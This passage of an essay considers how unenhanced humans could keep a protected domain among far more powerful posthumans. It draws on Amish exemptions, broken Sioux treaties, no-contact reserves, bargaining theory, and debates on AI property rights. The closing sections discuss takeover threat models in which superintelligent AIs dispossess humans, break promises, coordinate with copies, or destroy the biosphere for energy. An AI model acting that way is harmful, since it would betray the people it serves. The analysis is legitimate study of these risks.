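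During the outbreak, health workers vaccinated more than 10,000 people. Many Amish families evidently accepted the vaccine once it was free, nearby and urgent, so the low vaccination rate beforehand did not mean that everyone firmly opposed it. The enforcer could likewise misjudge what residents of the protected domain want if it asked only their leaders. It would do better to offer medical help to each household.

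Crime is a worse case. In 2020 the journalist Sarah McClure, writing for *Cosmopolitan* and Type Investigations, identified 52 official cases of child sexual assault among the Amish in seven states over two decades. Nearly all the victims she interviewed said that relatives or church leaders had discouraged them from going to the police. Her count does not show that abuse is more common among the Amish than among their neighbours. But when a church handles such offences itself, a child may have nobody else to tell. The enforcer would therefore need a right to speak privately with children as well as adults, because waiting until a victim grows up would be too late.

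Limited schooling makes leaving harder in a less visible way. Under *Yoder*, an Amish girl can finish her formal education at about 14, and if she decides to leave at 20, she has to look for work without a high-school diploma. The exemption protects the community partly through this obstacle, and nobody knows how much it contributes to the 85% retention rate. The usual worry about exit rights therefore applies even to a group whose members have a genuine choice as adults.

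### Where the comparison fails

People who leave the Amish join neighbours with the same bodies, lifespans and range of talents. They can learn to drive, take an evening class and still visit their parents. A baseline human who became posthuman might find after a century that she had little left to say to the people she grew up with, even if she could return. Shared biology also gives outsiders a reason to interfere with the Amish, because measles can spread from Amish children to others. Posthumans who could not catch human diseases would not have that reason, but they might also care less about an epidemic in the domain.

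The Amish are citizens as well, and like any small minority that shares its rights with larger groups, they can benefit from cases that other people win. The Minnesota Court of Appeals relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions when it ruled for the four men. A Catholic foster-care agency had won one, and the other concerned a death-row prisoner who wanted his pastor to touch him during his execution. The New York plaintiffs got their second hearing because of a case brought by parents in Maryland.

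The designers of a settlement could likewise protect the baseline domain with a rule that also protects posthuman communities from one another. Many posthumans would then have their own reasons to defend the rule. A special statute for baseline humans would have fewer defenders, and posthumans could repeal it without giving up any protection of their own.

The Amish are only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, but their share is rising, whereas the share of unenhanced humans would probably fall. If digital minds doubled in number every month, they would go through as many doublings in two years as the Amish do in about 530, so even the largest unenhanced families could not keep up.

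The Amish also trade in the same markets as everyone else. They sell food and furniture, and they usually buy farms at the market price. Their neighbours would gain almost nothing by expelling them, and anyone who wants an Amish farm can make an offer for it. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a stronger society treats a weaker people whose land it badly wants and could seize for less than the price of buying it.

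## Checking the design against broken treaties and no-contact reserves

The United States had promised by treaty to keep settlers off land that belonged to the Sioux, a group of peoples on the northern Great Plains. In the 1870s American settlers badly wanted that land, and the United States was strong enough to take it. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in detail how the promise failed.

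### A domain granted by treaty

The Sioux made the treaty from a position of strength. They had fought the Army under Red Cloud in 1866 and 1867 to keep settlers off land that an earlier treaty recognised as theirs. A historian whom the Court cites wrote in 1904 that this was the only time the United States had gone to war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded.

The Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) gave the Sioux a reservation covering about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. Outsiders could not settle on it or cross it without authorisation. The Sioux could also hunt on certain lands beyond it, and for four years the government would feed those who could not feed themselves. No later treaty could give up any of the reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

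The treaty with the Sioux had much of what a designer of a protected domain would want. It specified the land, controlled entry, and included a consent rule that a few leaders could not bypass. But it had no independent enforcer. The army that had just fought the Sioux was supposed to keep trespassers off their land.

### Gold in the Black Hills

The arrangement brought relative peace for six years. Then, in the summer of 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led nearly a thousand soldiers and teamsters into the Black Hills to find a site for a military post and to check rumours of gold. By mid-August they had confirmed that there was gold, and newspapers across the country reported it.

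At first the Army turned prospectors back, sometimes by force. But General Philip Sheridan, who gave those orders, also said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the Black Hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million.

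That November Sheridan reported that President Grant had decided the Army should stop resisting the miners, because resistance "only increased their desire and complicated the troubles". Officers were to carry out the decision quietly and keep it confidential. More settlers arrived. No law had changed, so anyone who read the treaty would have thought the Sioux were as well protected as before. Residents of a protected domain should therefore count the trespassers their enforcer removes.

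In December the government ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by 31 January or be treated as hostile, although the treaty allowed them to hunt where they were. Winter made the order impossible to obey. The Army attacked, and the Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. Those who later surrendered lost their horses and weapons and could no longer hunt. In August Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. The threat eventually led some Sioux to sign, and it did not breach the treaty's promise of rations because that promise had expired in 1872.

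A new commission arrived with an agreement already written. Only about 10% of the adult Sioux men signed, far short of the required three-quarters, but Congress made the agreement law on 28 February 1877. The Sioux lost more than 7 million acres, less than nine years after the land was guaranteed to them.

### An award the Sioux refused

The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920. They filed in 1923, lost in 1942, and lost again in 1954 before a new claims commission. The commission later reopened the case because their former lawyers had presented it badly. In 1974 it found that the government had taken the land, but an appeals court ruled the next year that the 1942 decision barred the constitutional claim. Congress removed that bar in 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux in 1980, with one justice dissenting.

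The government argued that the courts should presume Congress had acted for the Sioux's benefit. The Supreme Court replied that a trustee may exchange a ward's land only if he tries in good faith to give the ward its full value. Nobody in Congress had treated the food rations promised to the Sioux as a fair price for the Black Hills. The government eventually spent at least $43 million on the rations, but the Court considered what Congress thought it was giving in 1877. It found that Congress had offered the rations to turn people who had lost their hunting grounds into farmers.

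The Sioux were owed the land's value in 1877, $17.1 million, with simple interest of 5% a year:

17.1 + (17.1 × 0.05 × 103) ≈ $105 million.

Fortune (2024) gives the same total, while PBS (2011) puts the sum at $102 million. If the interest had compounded, the debt would have been about $2.6 billion. A government that invested the purchase price at 5% in 1877 could therefore have paid the award and kept about 96% of the proceeds. The Sioux received no interest on about $450,000 of gold that trespassers dug before the act of 1877, because the lower court did not count that mining as a taking by the government.

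The Sioux tribes refused the money because accepting it would have amounted to selling the Black Hills. The government invested it for them, and outsiders don't know how much the fund now holds. Nauman, a journalist who covers the tribes, reported speculation in 2025 that it had earned more than $1 billion, while the legal scholar Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the fund above $2 billion. When CNN asked for the balance, the Oglala Sioux objected that publishing it would make outsiders bargain harder and increase the pressure to pay the money out. Some tribal members want it paid out because they think the land will never be returned.

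If an owner can win only money in court, a stronger party can take her property without her consent and later pay a price the court sets. That protection is too weak for a domain whose residents want to live there. The enforcer would need the power to remove trespassers and return land, and any damages for the years of occupation should carry compound interest so that the occupier gains nothing by delay.

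### Congress as judge of its own promises

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache of what is now Oklahoma also had a treaty that required three-quarters of adult men to approve any loss of reservation land. In 1892 government commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. The government's local agent certified the number of adult men as 562, which made 456 signatures enough. According to the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Interior Department later told the Senate that payment rolls showed 639 men aged 21 or over. By that count the agreement was 23 signatures short, and if men counted as adults from 18, it was 87 short.

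The tribes also said that interpreters had deceived them about the terms, including the price, which was about $1 an acre instead of $2.50. In 1899 a council attended by 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress approved an amended version in 1900 as part of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in June 1901. The next month, while his appeal was pending, President McKinley proclaimed that settlers could claim the land from 6 August. The Supreme Court did not rule until January 1903, 17 months after the land had opened to settlers.

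The Court did not decide whether there had been fraud or who had counted correctly. It held that Congress could override a treaty with Native Americans, that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that these questions were for Congress alone. A consent rule gave the tribes little protection once the other party could decide whether they had consented. The 1980 ruling weakened the presumption of good faith in cases about compensation, but it left Congress with the power to break treaties if it paid.

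### Land lost through allotment

Under the Dawes Act of 1887, officials divided many reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. They then declared the remaining land surplus and sold it to settlers. According to the history magazine Origins, after the Cherokee chief reported in 1885 that every family in his nation had a home, Senator Henry Dawes, who designed the law, complained that people who owned land in common lacked selfishness, "which is the bottom of civilization".

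Native land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 65%, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres. Kiowa holdings fell by over 90%, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. Some of the land was seized directly, but Rutgers University notes that many owners sold because the government had given them neither training nor equipment to farm their plots.

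This is strong evidence for holding the domain's land jointly, because a family that cannot feed itself will sell its land. Many supporters of allotment thought it was benevolent, because they believed private property would civilise people they regarded as backward. Posthumans who wanted to improve their unenhanced neighbours might do as much damage as posthumans who wanted their land.

### Why the promises became harder to keep

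The US government made the treaty of 1868 before it knew what the Black Hills contained. Any list of a domain's valuable resources will be out of date as soon as somebody finds a use for something not on it. Posthumans might have no interest in a valley until they learned to use its heat or some mineral that humans had always thrown away. Keeping the agreement might then require them to give up much more than it did at the start, even if neither side had broken it.

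Private settlers moved into the Black Hills before the state acted. Once thousands of them were there, keeping the treaty meant using soldiers against American citizens for the sake of people who were not citizens. Grant may well have been right that the miners would keep coming. A posthuman government could likewise make a sincere promise and later be unwilling to remove its own people. The best time to enforce a border is when the first few trespassers arrive, because every later removal is harder.

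The government also controlled the Sioux's remedy. Congress decided whether, when, and on what terms they could sue, and the judges were officials of the country the Sioux were suing. An independent enforcer would improve on this only if residents could start a case without anyone's permission and the enforcer had to keep the situation unchanged until it ruled, which Lone Wolf needed more than a quick decision.

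### Reserves that keep outsiders away

Some governments protect much weaker peoples by barring almost all contact with them. North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman chain, has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants, who usually drive visitors off with arrows. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from landing without permission, and Indian patrols watch the surrounding waters. Officials and anthropologists used to bring the islanders coconuts, but India ended those visits in the 1990s, partly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases.

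In November 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him to North Sentinel Island, where the inhabitants killed him. The police arrested the people who had helped him but did not charge any islander or recover his body. India claims the island as its territory but in practice does not apply its homicide law there, so the islanders have more self-rule than the Amish or any American tribe.

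As far as anyone knows, North Sentinel has little that outsiders want. India has been less protective of places that do. A trunk road runs through the reserve of the Jarawa, another Andaman people, who avoided most contact until the late 1990s. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the local authorities to close that stretch, but they kept it open. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, the home of a few hundred Shompen, many of whom avoid outsiders. The regulation of 1956 covers all three peoples, so the difference in protection probably has more to do with what outsiders want from the land than with the law.

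Brazil once sent teams to make contact with isolated peoples, often ahead of road-builders. One such team reached the Panará in 1973, and within two years disease had killed most of them, leaving 79 survivors. Since 1987 the policy of the government's indigenous agency, Funai, has been to leave isolated groups alone unless contact is necessary for their survival. It also tries to keep loggers, miners and ranchers off their land.

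How well no-contact reserves work depends on who governs. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, protects territories it has not finished marking out with temporary orders that officials must keep renewing. The Piripkura, a people with three known survivors, depend on one of these orders. In 2021, under President Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted more mining and farming in the Amazon, Funai renewed it for only six months. By 2022 there were perhaps 20,000 illegal miners in the territory of the Yanomami, which also contains at least one isolated group. The next government began removing them in 2023. The Piripkura order is a good argument for charters that stay in force without needing renewal.

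The indigenous rights campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries in a report of October 2025. It found that nearly 65% faced threats from logging, about 40% from mining and about 20% from agribusiness, with some facing more than one. It warned that half could be wiped out within ten years if governments and companies did not act. That forecast comes from a campaigner, and Survival also has a reason to prefer high counts. Governments can have a reason to prefer low ones, because recognising a group may oblige them to close its land to business. In figures from the early 2020s, Funai had 114 records of isolated groups in Brazil but had confirmed only 28. The true number probably lies between those figures, since some records may describe the same people twice, or people who have died.

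A no-contact reserve would be a poor model for the whole settlement. Nobody can tell an islander about vaccines or ask whether she wants to leave, so the reserve fails every test of informed exit. Its residents may not know they have a protector, and they cannot complain when it stops protecting them, so other people have to complain on their behalf. In Brazil, a national indigenous organisation sued for isolated peoples, and in 2022 a Supreme Court justice ordered the government to protect their land.

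### Protections that grew stronger

The no-contact policies are evidence that a wide power gap doesn't always end in dispossession. Brazil could have crushed any isolated group as easily in 1987 as in 1973, but it chose to interfere with them less. The Panará later recovered part of their homeland and won damages from the state, so they did better than the Sioux even though there were far fewer of them.

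In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a promise that Oklahoma had ignored for more than a century. The state had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sexual offences against a child. He argued that only a federal court could try him because the crimes took place on the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's reservation. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed. The Court found, by five votes to four, that Congress had broken many promises to the Muscogee but had never abolished their reservation, which covers about 3 million acres and includes most of Tulsa. Origins reports that judges have since recognised the reservations of the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Seminole and Quapaw as well.

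*McGirt* (2020) mainly changed who may prosecute crimes. No homeowner in Tulsa had to give up a house, because allotment had already moved most of the land into private hands and the Court did not reverse that. The majority also repeated, citing *Lone Wolf*, that Congress can break its treaties if it says so clearly. In 2022 the Court gave states back some power to prosecute crimes on reservations. *McGirt* is therefore better evidence that courts will enforce an old promise when most voters lose little by it than that they will enforce one however much voters lose.

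A recent dispute in the Black Hills is a harder test, because outsiders wanted the minerals. Between 2012 and 2018, Sioux tribes bought back parts of Pe'Sla, a meadow they use for ceremonies. In 2026 a company began drilling for graphite nearby, with a permit from the U.S. Forest Service. Associated Press' *Tribes sue to halt exploratory drilling in Black Hills* (2026) reports that nine tribes sued, arguing that the agency had approved the project without an environmental review and despite an agreed two-mile buffer. Protesters also occupied the drilling site. A judge paused the work for 14 days on 4 May, and the company left three days later, according to *Native Americans drive mining company off sacred land* (2026), an openly partisan account in the socialist newspaper Workers World.

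The tribes' case relied on historic preservation and environmental laws that also protect other Americans, much as the Amish have benefited from general rules on religious freedom. The tribes could sue at once, without waiting for Congress's permission. They also had outside supporters, and the company wanted to explore for a mineral it could look for elsewhere. In 1876 the Sioux had no court that would hear their case, few allies with any power, and a gold field under their land.

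### How much a few cases can prove

Those differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. The Indian comparison suggests that the value of the land is very important, because the law was the same for all three peoples. The Jarawa road also shows that a court ruling is not enough if officials ignore it. The Sioux case also suggests that land value matters, since the price of the Black Hills changed far more between 1873 and 1875 than the power gap could have. But the railways were advancing and the buffalo herds shrinking in the same years, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of land value.

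A failure rate calculated from these examples would be unreliable. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations, and the best-known are often the ones it broke most flagrantly. The breaches were also not independent, because the *Lone Wolf* decision made later ones easier and a single policy of allotment broke up many reservations at once. For isolated peoples, the bias runs the other way, because groups that died out before anyone recorded them are missing from every count, which makes isolation look safer than it was.

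A few cases can still refute a general claim. Fort Laramie shows that clear boundaries and a demanding consent rule are not always enough to protect a weaker people, and North Sentinel shows that a much stronger neighbour does not always take what it can. Neither comes close to showing that an enforcer could meet a target of 90% over a lifetime.

Courts may also be less useful to unenhanced humans than the American record suggests. In 1980 Mario Gonzalez, the Oglala Sioux's attorney, stopped payment of the Black Hills award to his tribe by using the law of the country that had taken the land. He could use that law because people of ordinary human ability had written it, which would not be true of posthuman law.

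## Testing whether the stronger side would keep its promise

People who can neither fight a stronger neighbour nor argue in its courts have to rely on it to keep its word. David Hume concluded in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that creatures in that position would have no rights to appeal to.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume imagines a rational species that lives among humans but is so weak, in body and mind, that it can never resist them or make them suffer for mistreating it. He thinks that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people. The creatures could own nothing by right, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," and they would have to hand over whatever people wanted.

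This follows from Hume's theory of property. People need rules about who owns what because goods and generosity are both limited. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with such rules, and shipwreck survivors commit no crime by grabbing whatever might save them. Hume thinks the rules are just as useless between the strong and the powerless, because the strong suffer no inconvenience without them.

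On this view, baseline humans would own the protected domain only as long as they could make trouble for posthumans. After that they would live there by permission, even if the terms of the settlement had not changed. An old promise would not help them, because Hume counts keeping promises as part of justice and holds that whatever makes justice useless also suspends its obligation. A promise that people made before they transformed, while everyone was still roughly equal, would therefore bind them afterward only under a different theory of promising.

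But Hume's argument has a gap. He says that justice arises from its usefulness to the public, and secure property would be very useful to the weak creatures. He can ignore that benefit only because he has already decided that they and their masters do not form a society, which he thinks requires some degree of equality. A reader who counts every rational being as part of the public will reach the opposite conclusion from the same premise.

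His historical examples also give little reason to expect gentle treatment. He writes that Europeans were tempted to see themselves as above Native Americans in the way humans are above animals, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. He is more hopeful about women. He says men could keep women in subjection by force if they acted together, but women can usually break up the men's alliance with their charms. That explanation has dated badly, but it contains the important observation that weak people can be fairly safe if the strong cannot stay united against them.

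The philosopher David Gauthier bases a moral theory on a related idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that morality consists of the constraints that self-interested people would rationally accept because each gains when everyone accepts them. On this view, people have no reason to accept constraints in dealing with someone who can neither benefit nor harm them. Gauthier acknowledges that this morality excludes animals and people too severely disabled to contribute.

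Critics object that if people lose their claim to fair treatment when they lose their strength, as such a theory implies, then the strong can escape their obligations to others by making them helpless. Gauthier tries to prevent this with a proviso that nobody may better his own position by making others worse off than they would have been without him. The proviso would forbid posthumans to ruin the domain's farms and then offer its hungry residents a deal. But Gauthier thinks people have reason to respect the proviso only if they expect to gain from cooperation. It would therefore stop binding posthumans once they no longer expected to gain from cooperating with baseline humans, which is when baseline humans would need it most.

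Unlike Hume, Gauthier argues that rational people would become the kind of people who keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them, because others make agreements only with people like that. People who hoped to become posthuman would have this reason to be trustworthy while they still needed their neighbours' consent. But the argument works only if people can tell, at least roughly, whom to trust. Baseline humans might lose most of their ability to judge their neighbours once those neighbours had been transformed, and a disposition acquired before the transformation might not survive the rebuilding of the brain.

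### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

Suppose both sides sincerely want a deal. Fighting is destructive, so there should be some division that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to bind themselves to the deal.

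Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars have focused too much on hidden information as a cause of war. Enemies in a long civil war usually know each other's strength well and keep fighting anyway. Britain went to war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much. So if baseline humans learned exactly what posthumans intended, they might have more reason to fight.

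In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of income. Each can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys part of the stream, and the balance of strength shifts over time. The side that is growing stronger can keep the peace only by promising future payments. Once it is strong enough, it will want to stop paying. The other side can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage.

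The bargain fails if, from one period to the next, the shift in what the growing side could take by force is larger than what peace saves. Powell works out the case of a single shift between sides that care about the future almost as much as the present. The side that is about to weaken will fight if

fall in its chance of winning × (1 − fraction destroyed) > fraction destroyed.

The bargain can also fail when there is an advantage to striking first, because a side that waits lets its opponent strike first, which works like a sudden shift in strength. It can also fail when one side demands something that is itself a source of strength, as in Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, a first-strike advantage or a single concession can cause a war in this way only if it moves the odds of winning by more than 25 percentage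 points.

Smaller concessions are dangerous in a different way, because a domain could disappear through a series of demands that were each not worth resisting. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one state keeps demanding a little more territory and the other never fights, because meeting each demand leaves it no worse off than war would.

### A case with eleven periods

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a society produces 100 units in each of 11 periods. Some members want to transform themselves, and the rest must either allow this or fight now to forbid it. Fighting would leave the winner 80 units a period. The rest would win a fight with probability 0.6 now, but 0.05 once the others had transformed. That fall of 0.55, multiplied by the 0.8 share of output left after fighting, is 0.44. This is more than the 0.2 share that fighting destroys, so Powell's test predicts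 war.

Adding up the 11 periods gives the same answer. For baseline humans, fighting now is worth

0.6 × 80 × 11 = 528.

If baseline humans allow the transformation, they can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, posthumans need to offer them only what they could expect from a war they would probably lose, which is 0.05 × 80 = 4 a period. Peace is then worth 100 + (10 × 4) = 140 to baseline humans. Even if baseline humans could dictate the later terms, posthumans would refuse anything below the 0.95 × 80 = 76 a period they could expect from war. That would leave baseline humans 24 a period, or 100 + (10 × 24) = 340 in all.

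So the baseline humans start a war that leaves both sides worse off than a binding promise of equal shares would. Such a promise would be worth 550 to each side, whereas fighting is worth 528 to one and 352 to the other. The baseline humans fight because nobody can make the promise binding, and they do it to stop other people from changing their own bodies. People who want to transform therefore have a strong interest of their own in finding a guarantee.

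A slower transformation would avoid the war. Suppose the baseline humans' chance of winning fell evenly from 0.6 to 0.05 over the 11 periods. The two sides could then agree on payments to the baseline humans that started at 92 and fell by about 9 each period to 4. These payments also add up to 528, and neither side would do better by fighting at any point. But the slower change would not preserve the baseline humans' domain, because the payments would shrink as their strength declined, leaving them with 4 units out of 100 at the end.

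Now suppose that transformation makes the society vastly richer, so that output reaches 1,000,000 a period from the second period on, and that posthumans promise baseline humans 0.01% of it. Suppose also that the humans' later chance of winning a war is practically nil. (A 5% chance of winning so much would be worth 40,000 a period, and they could bargain with it.)

| Choice | Worth to baseline humans over 11 periods |
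|---|---|
| Fight now | 528 |
| Peace with no guarantee, output stays at 100 | 140 to 340 |
| Peace with guaranteed equal shares, output stays at 100 | 550 |
| Peace with 0.01% of 1,000,000 promised but not guaranteed | 100 |
| Peace with 0.01% of 1,000,000 truly guaranteed | 1,100 |

Whether posthumans would keep their promise matters more than how large a share they promise. A guaranteed ten-thousandth of everything is worth twice as much as fighting, but a promise of half is worth no more than the 100 from the first period if posthumans are certain to break it.

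A larger share can make up for some doubt about the guarantee. A share of 0.01% beats fighting if the guarantee has at least a 43% chance of holding, and a share of 0.1% needs a chance of only 4.3%. But this calculation assumes that ten times the income is ten times as good, which few people would accept when the alternative is losing their home. If baseline humans care mainly about still having a domain at the end, the guarantee needs at least a 60% chance of holding, however large the share, because that is their chance of winning a war. A larger share also gives posthumans more to gain by taking it back.

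The model overstates what war can achieve because it assumes that the winner settles the matter permanently. People would still want to transform after losing, so the victors would have to enforce their ban in every later period. In 2007, the political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev similarly objected that this whole family of theories does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side completely, which wars rarely do.

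In another respect, the model's conclusion is too optimistic because it treats posthumans as a single party. Powell describes how a ruling faction may prefer a large share of a smaller total to a small share of a larger one if winning a war would help it stay in power. A posthuman ruling faction might therefore gain from breaking the promise even if posthumans as a whole would gain from keeping it.

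An enforcer could provide the missing guarantee that posthumans would keep their promise, but only if they could not corrupt the enforcer or become too powerful for it to control. It therefore matters whether posthumans would have any reason to keep their promise without an enforcer.

### The law that the strong use among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and safety from thieves, and cares little about the locals' values. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he recommends strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts,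 which older generations could use to save directly for their later years and to pay younger ones cheaply to stay loyal.

Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason the stronger side might keep its promise. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards. AIs that owned property would likewise hesitate to rob humans, since each might be robbed next. Assadi believes this would hold even if human labour were worthless and humans lived entirely on what they owned.

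A small human share strengthens the argument. If humans own 0.01% of everything, the average posthuman would increase her wealth by at most about 0.01% by helping to dispossess them. She would lose on balance if the theft raised her risk of losing everything by more than one in ten thousand.

But the theft might not raise her risk at all. In the American South, slaveholders kept millions of people in bondage for generations while courts enforced contracts and land titles between white owners. The seizure of the Black Hills did not make settlers afraid for their own farms either. The strong can keep their own property secure while denying that security to everyone else, as long as the excluded group is easy to define and nobody expects it to grow.

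Assadi sees this danger and names three arrangements that could replace a shared law: property rights for a single superintelligence, for beings that coordinate far better than humans, or for AIs only. He thinks a single AI is unlikely to race ahead of all the others, and gives a 5–10% chance that AI will improve its own software explosively. Against the other two arrangements, he points out that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach and still does not rob him. The comparison is less convincing because the ice-cream seller and Amazon's managers have the same police and courts.

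His historical evidence is mixed too. He argues that Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokees harmed Americans, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers and the wars became more costly. Despite this harm, the United States kept the land. Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which colonists benefited from total dispossession. The British colonists there shared no legal system with the inhabitants and found no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs, and safer if AIs joined human institutions gradually.

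If Hanson is right, a protected domain could weaken the protection it depends on. A separate territory with its own land law and a list of qualified residents identifies the group that an exception to that protection would need to name. Hanson would make the line between "them" and "us" less noticeable. The designers could do this by placing the domain's land in the same kind of trust that posthumans use for their own property. The risk of singling out the residents is another reason to prefer general rules to a special statute for baseline humans.

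### Trade with people who have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a promise of protection alone is never credible, because whatever one side gains from it, the other gives up. They discuss humans who promise not to switch off AIs, but the reasoning applies equally to posthumans who promise not to take a valley from unenhanced humans. Trade is different because both sides gain from it and want it to continue.

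In the illustration, a side that attacks first without retaliation gets 5,000 once and the game ends. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If they trade instead, each earns 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds trade has yielded more than the most successful attack, ignoring any preference for earlier gains. If trade continues indefinitely, it beats attacking only if each side values a gain in the next round at more than about 99.94% of the same gain now. Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well.

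Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today. They also describe an experiment in which randomly chosen Israelis who were allowed to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the parties in these cases differed little in ability, and each had things the other wanted.

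Economists' standard answer to the worry that humans would have nothing to sell is that even someone who is worse at everything can trade profitably. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, he gets twice as much food for the same energy, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

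The AI therefore saves 10 joules by trading, but it could make 500 videos if it took the human's 10,000 joules. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) makes this point about horses, which their owners sent to glue factories once cars were cheaper than hay. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both traders go on existing. It shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and still decided that the land was worth more to them than its inhabitants' work.

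Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They think human labour could keep its value indefinitely if AIs were short of something that humans do not use. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans do not consume chips. But if AIs were short of energy, which humans need to stay alive, the AIs would benefit from taking all of it and letting humans die. Salib and Goldstein also warn that trade may stop protecting humans if AIs can coordinate with huge numbers of their own copies.

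The protected domain would be a poor trading partner anyway, because its limits on technology and imports would leave posthumans with less to lose by ending the relationship. It might do better selling things that buyers value because an unenhanced person made them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans perform certain tasks. Posthumans who grew up as humans seem more likely than AIs to have such tastes, at least for a few centuries.

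### A precedent for beings stronger still

Posthumans might also worry about the precedent they would set. A posthuman who takes the domain because its owners are weak helps to establish that weakness is a sufficient reason, and someone who becomes stronger than her may one day treat her the same way. Assadi alludes to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who had no objection to discrimination against Jews until the Nazi regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

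The incentive could be enough even if she thinks she is unlikely ever to be at a stronger being's mercy. Suppose she sees a 1% chance of that, and thinks that having kept her promise to humans would raise her chance of being spared by one percentage point. Keeping the promise is then worth 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of everything she has, which equals the share she leaves to humans.

The second number, the percentage point, is the doubtful one. A stronger being would have to know about the precedent and care about it. The posthuman's own successors might, especially if they had learned their habits from her, but a visitor from another galaxy would have little reason to consult the history of the Earth. The posthuman could also keep her promise while somebody might be watching and stop when she was sure that nobody was.

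Some theorists think that very capable minds could coordinate without any contact, each keeping its promises because it predicts that similar minds will reason in the same way. If so, nobody would need to observe the precedent. Assadi calls the significance of such "acausal" coordination unclear, and it would be rash to rest the safety of a whole people on it. AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) also discusses partial expropriation. A precedent against total dispossession might do little to prevent this, because a posthuman who took half of the domain would set a precedent for her successors to take only half of what she has.

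### Whether cheap kindness is enough

All the reasons so far appeal to what posthumans would get in return. They might also protect the domain because they cared about the people in it, and they would give up very little by sparing the Earth once they had spread into space. Many people find this the most comforting reason.

Yudkowsky attacks the version of this argument that relies only on how little the stronger side would give up. He calculates that if a superintelligence were collecting all the Sun's light, leaving a gap for Earth would take about the same share of that light as $77 was of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford $77, but he does not send it to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky's point is that whether the superintelligence left the gap would depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to.

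Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an indifferent AI would have something to gain by destroying the living world, because it could burn plants and animals for energy. He thinks a square metre of living things might yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, although he gives the figure from memory.

Yudkowsky also doubts that easygoing superintelligences would save anyone. A company that built an AI satisfied with a small solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might create an ambitious one to do its work. This part of his argument applies best to minds that companies build for profit. A person who transforms herself has no investors to satisfy, but she may have to compete with minds that do.

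His argument covers only minds that do not care about humans at all, as he recognises. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepts that such minds would take the sunlight, but asks for a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about humans a little. Shulman, who co-wrote the proposals on digital minds, agrees with Christiano almost completely. A little care may be enough when protecting humans takes so small a share of resources.

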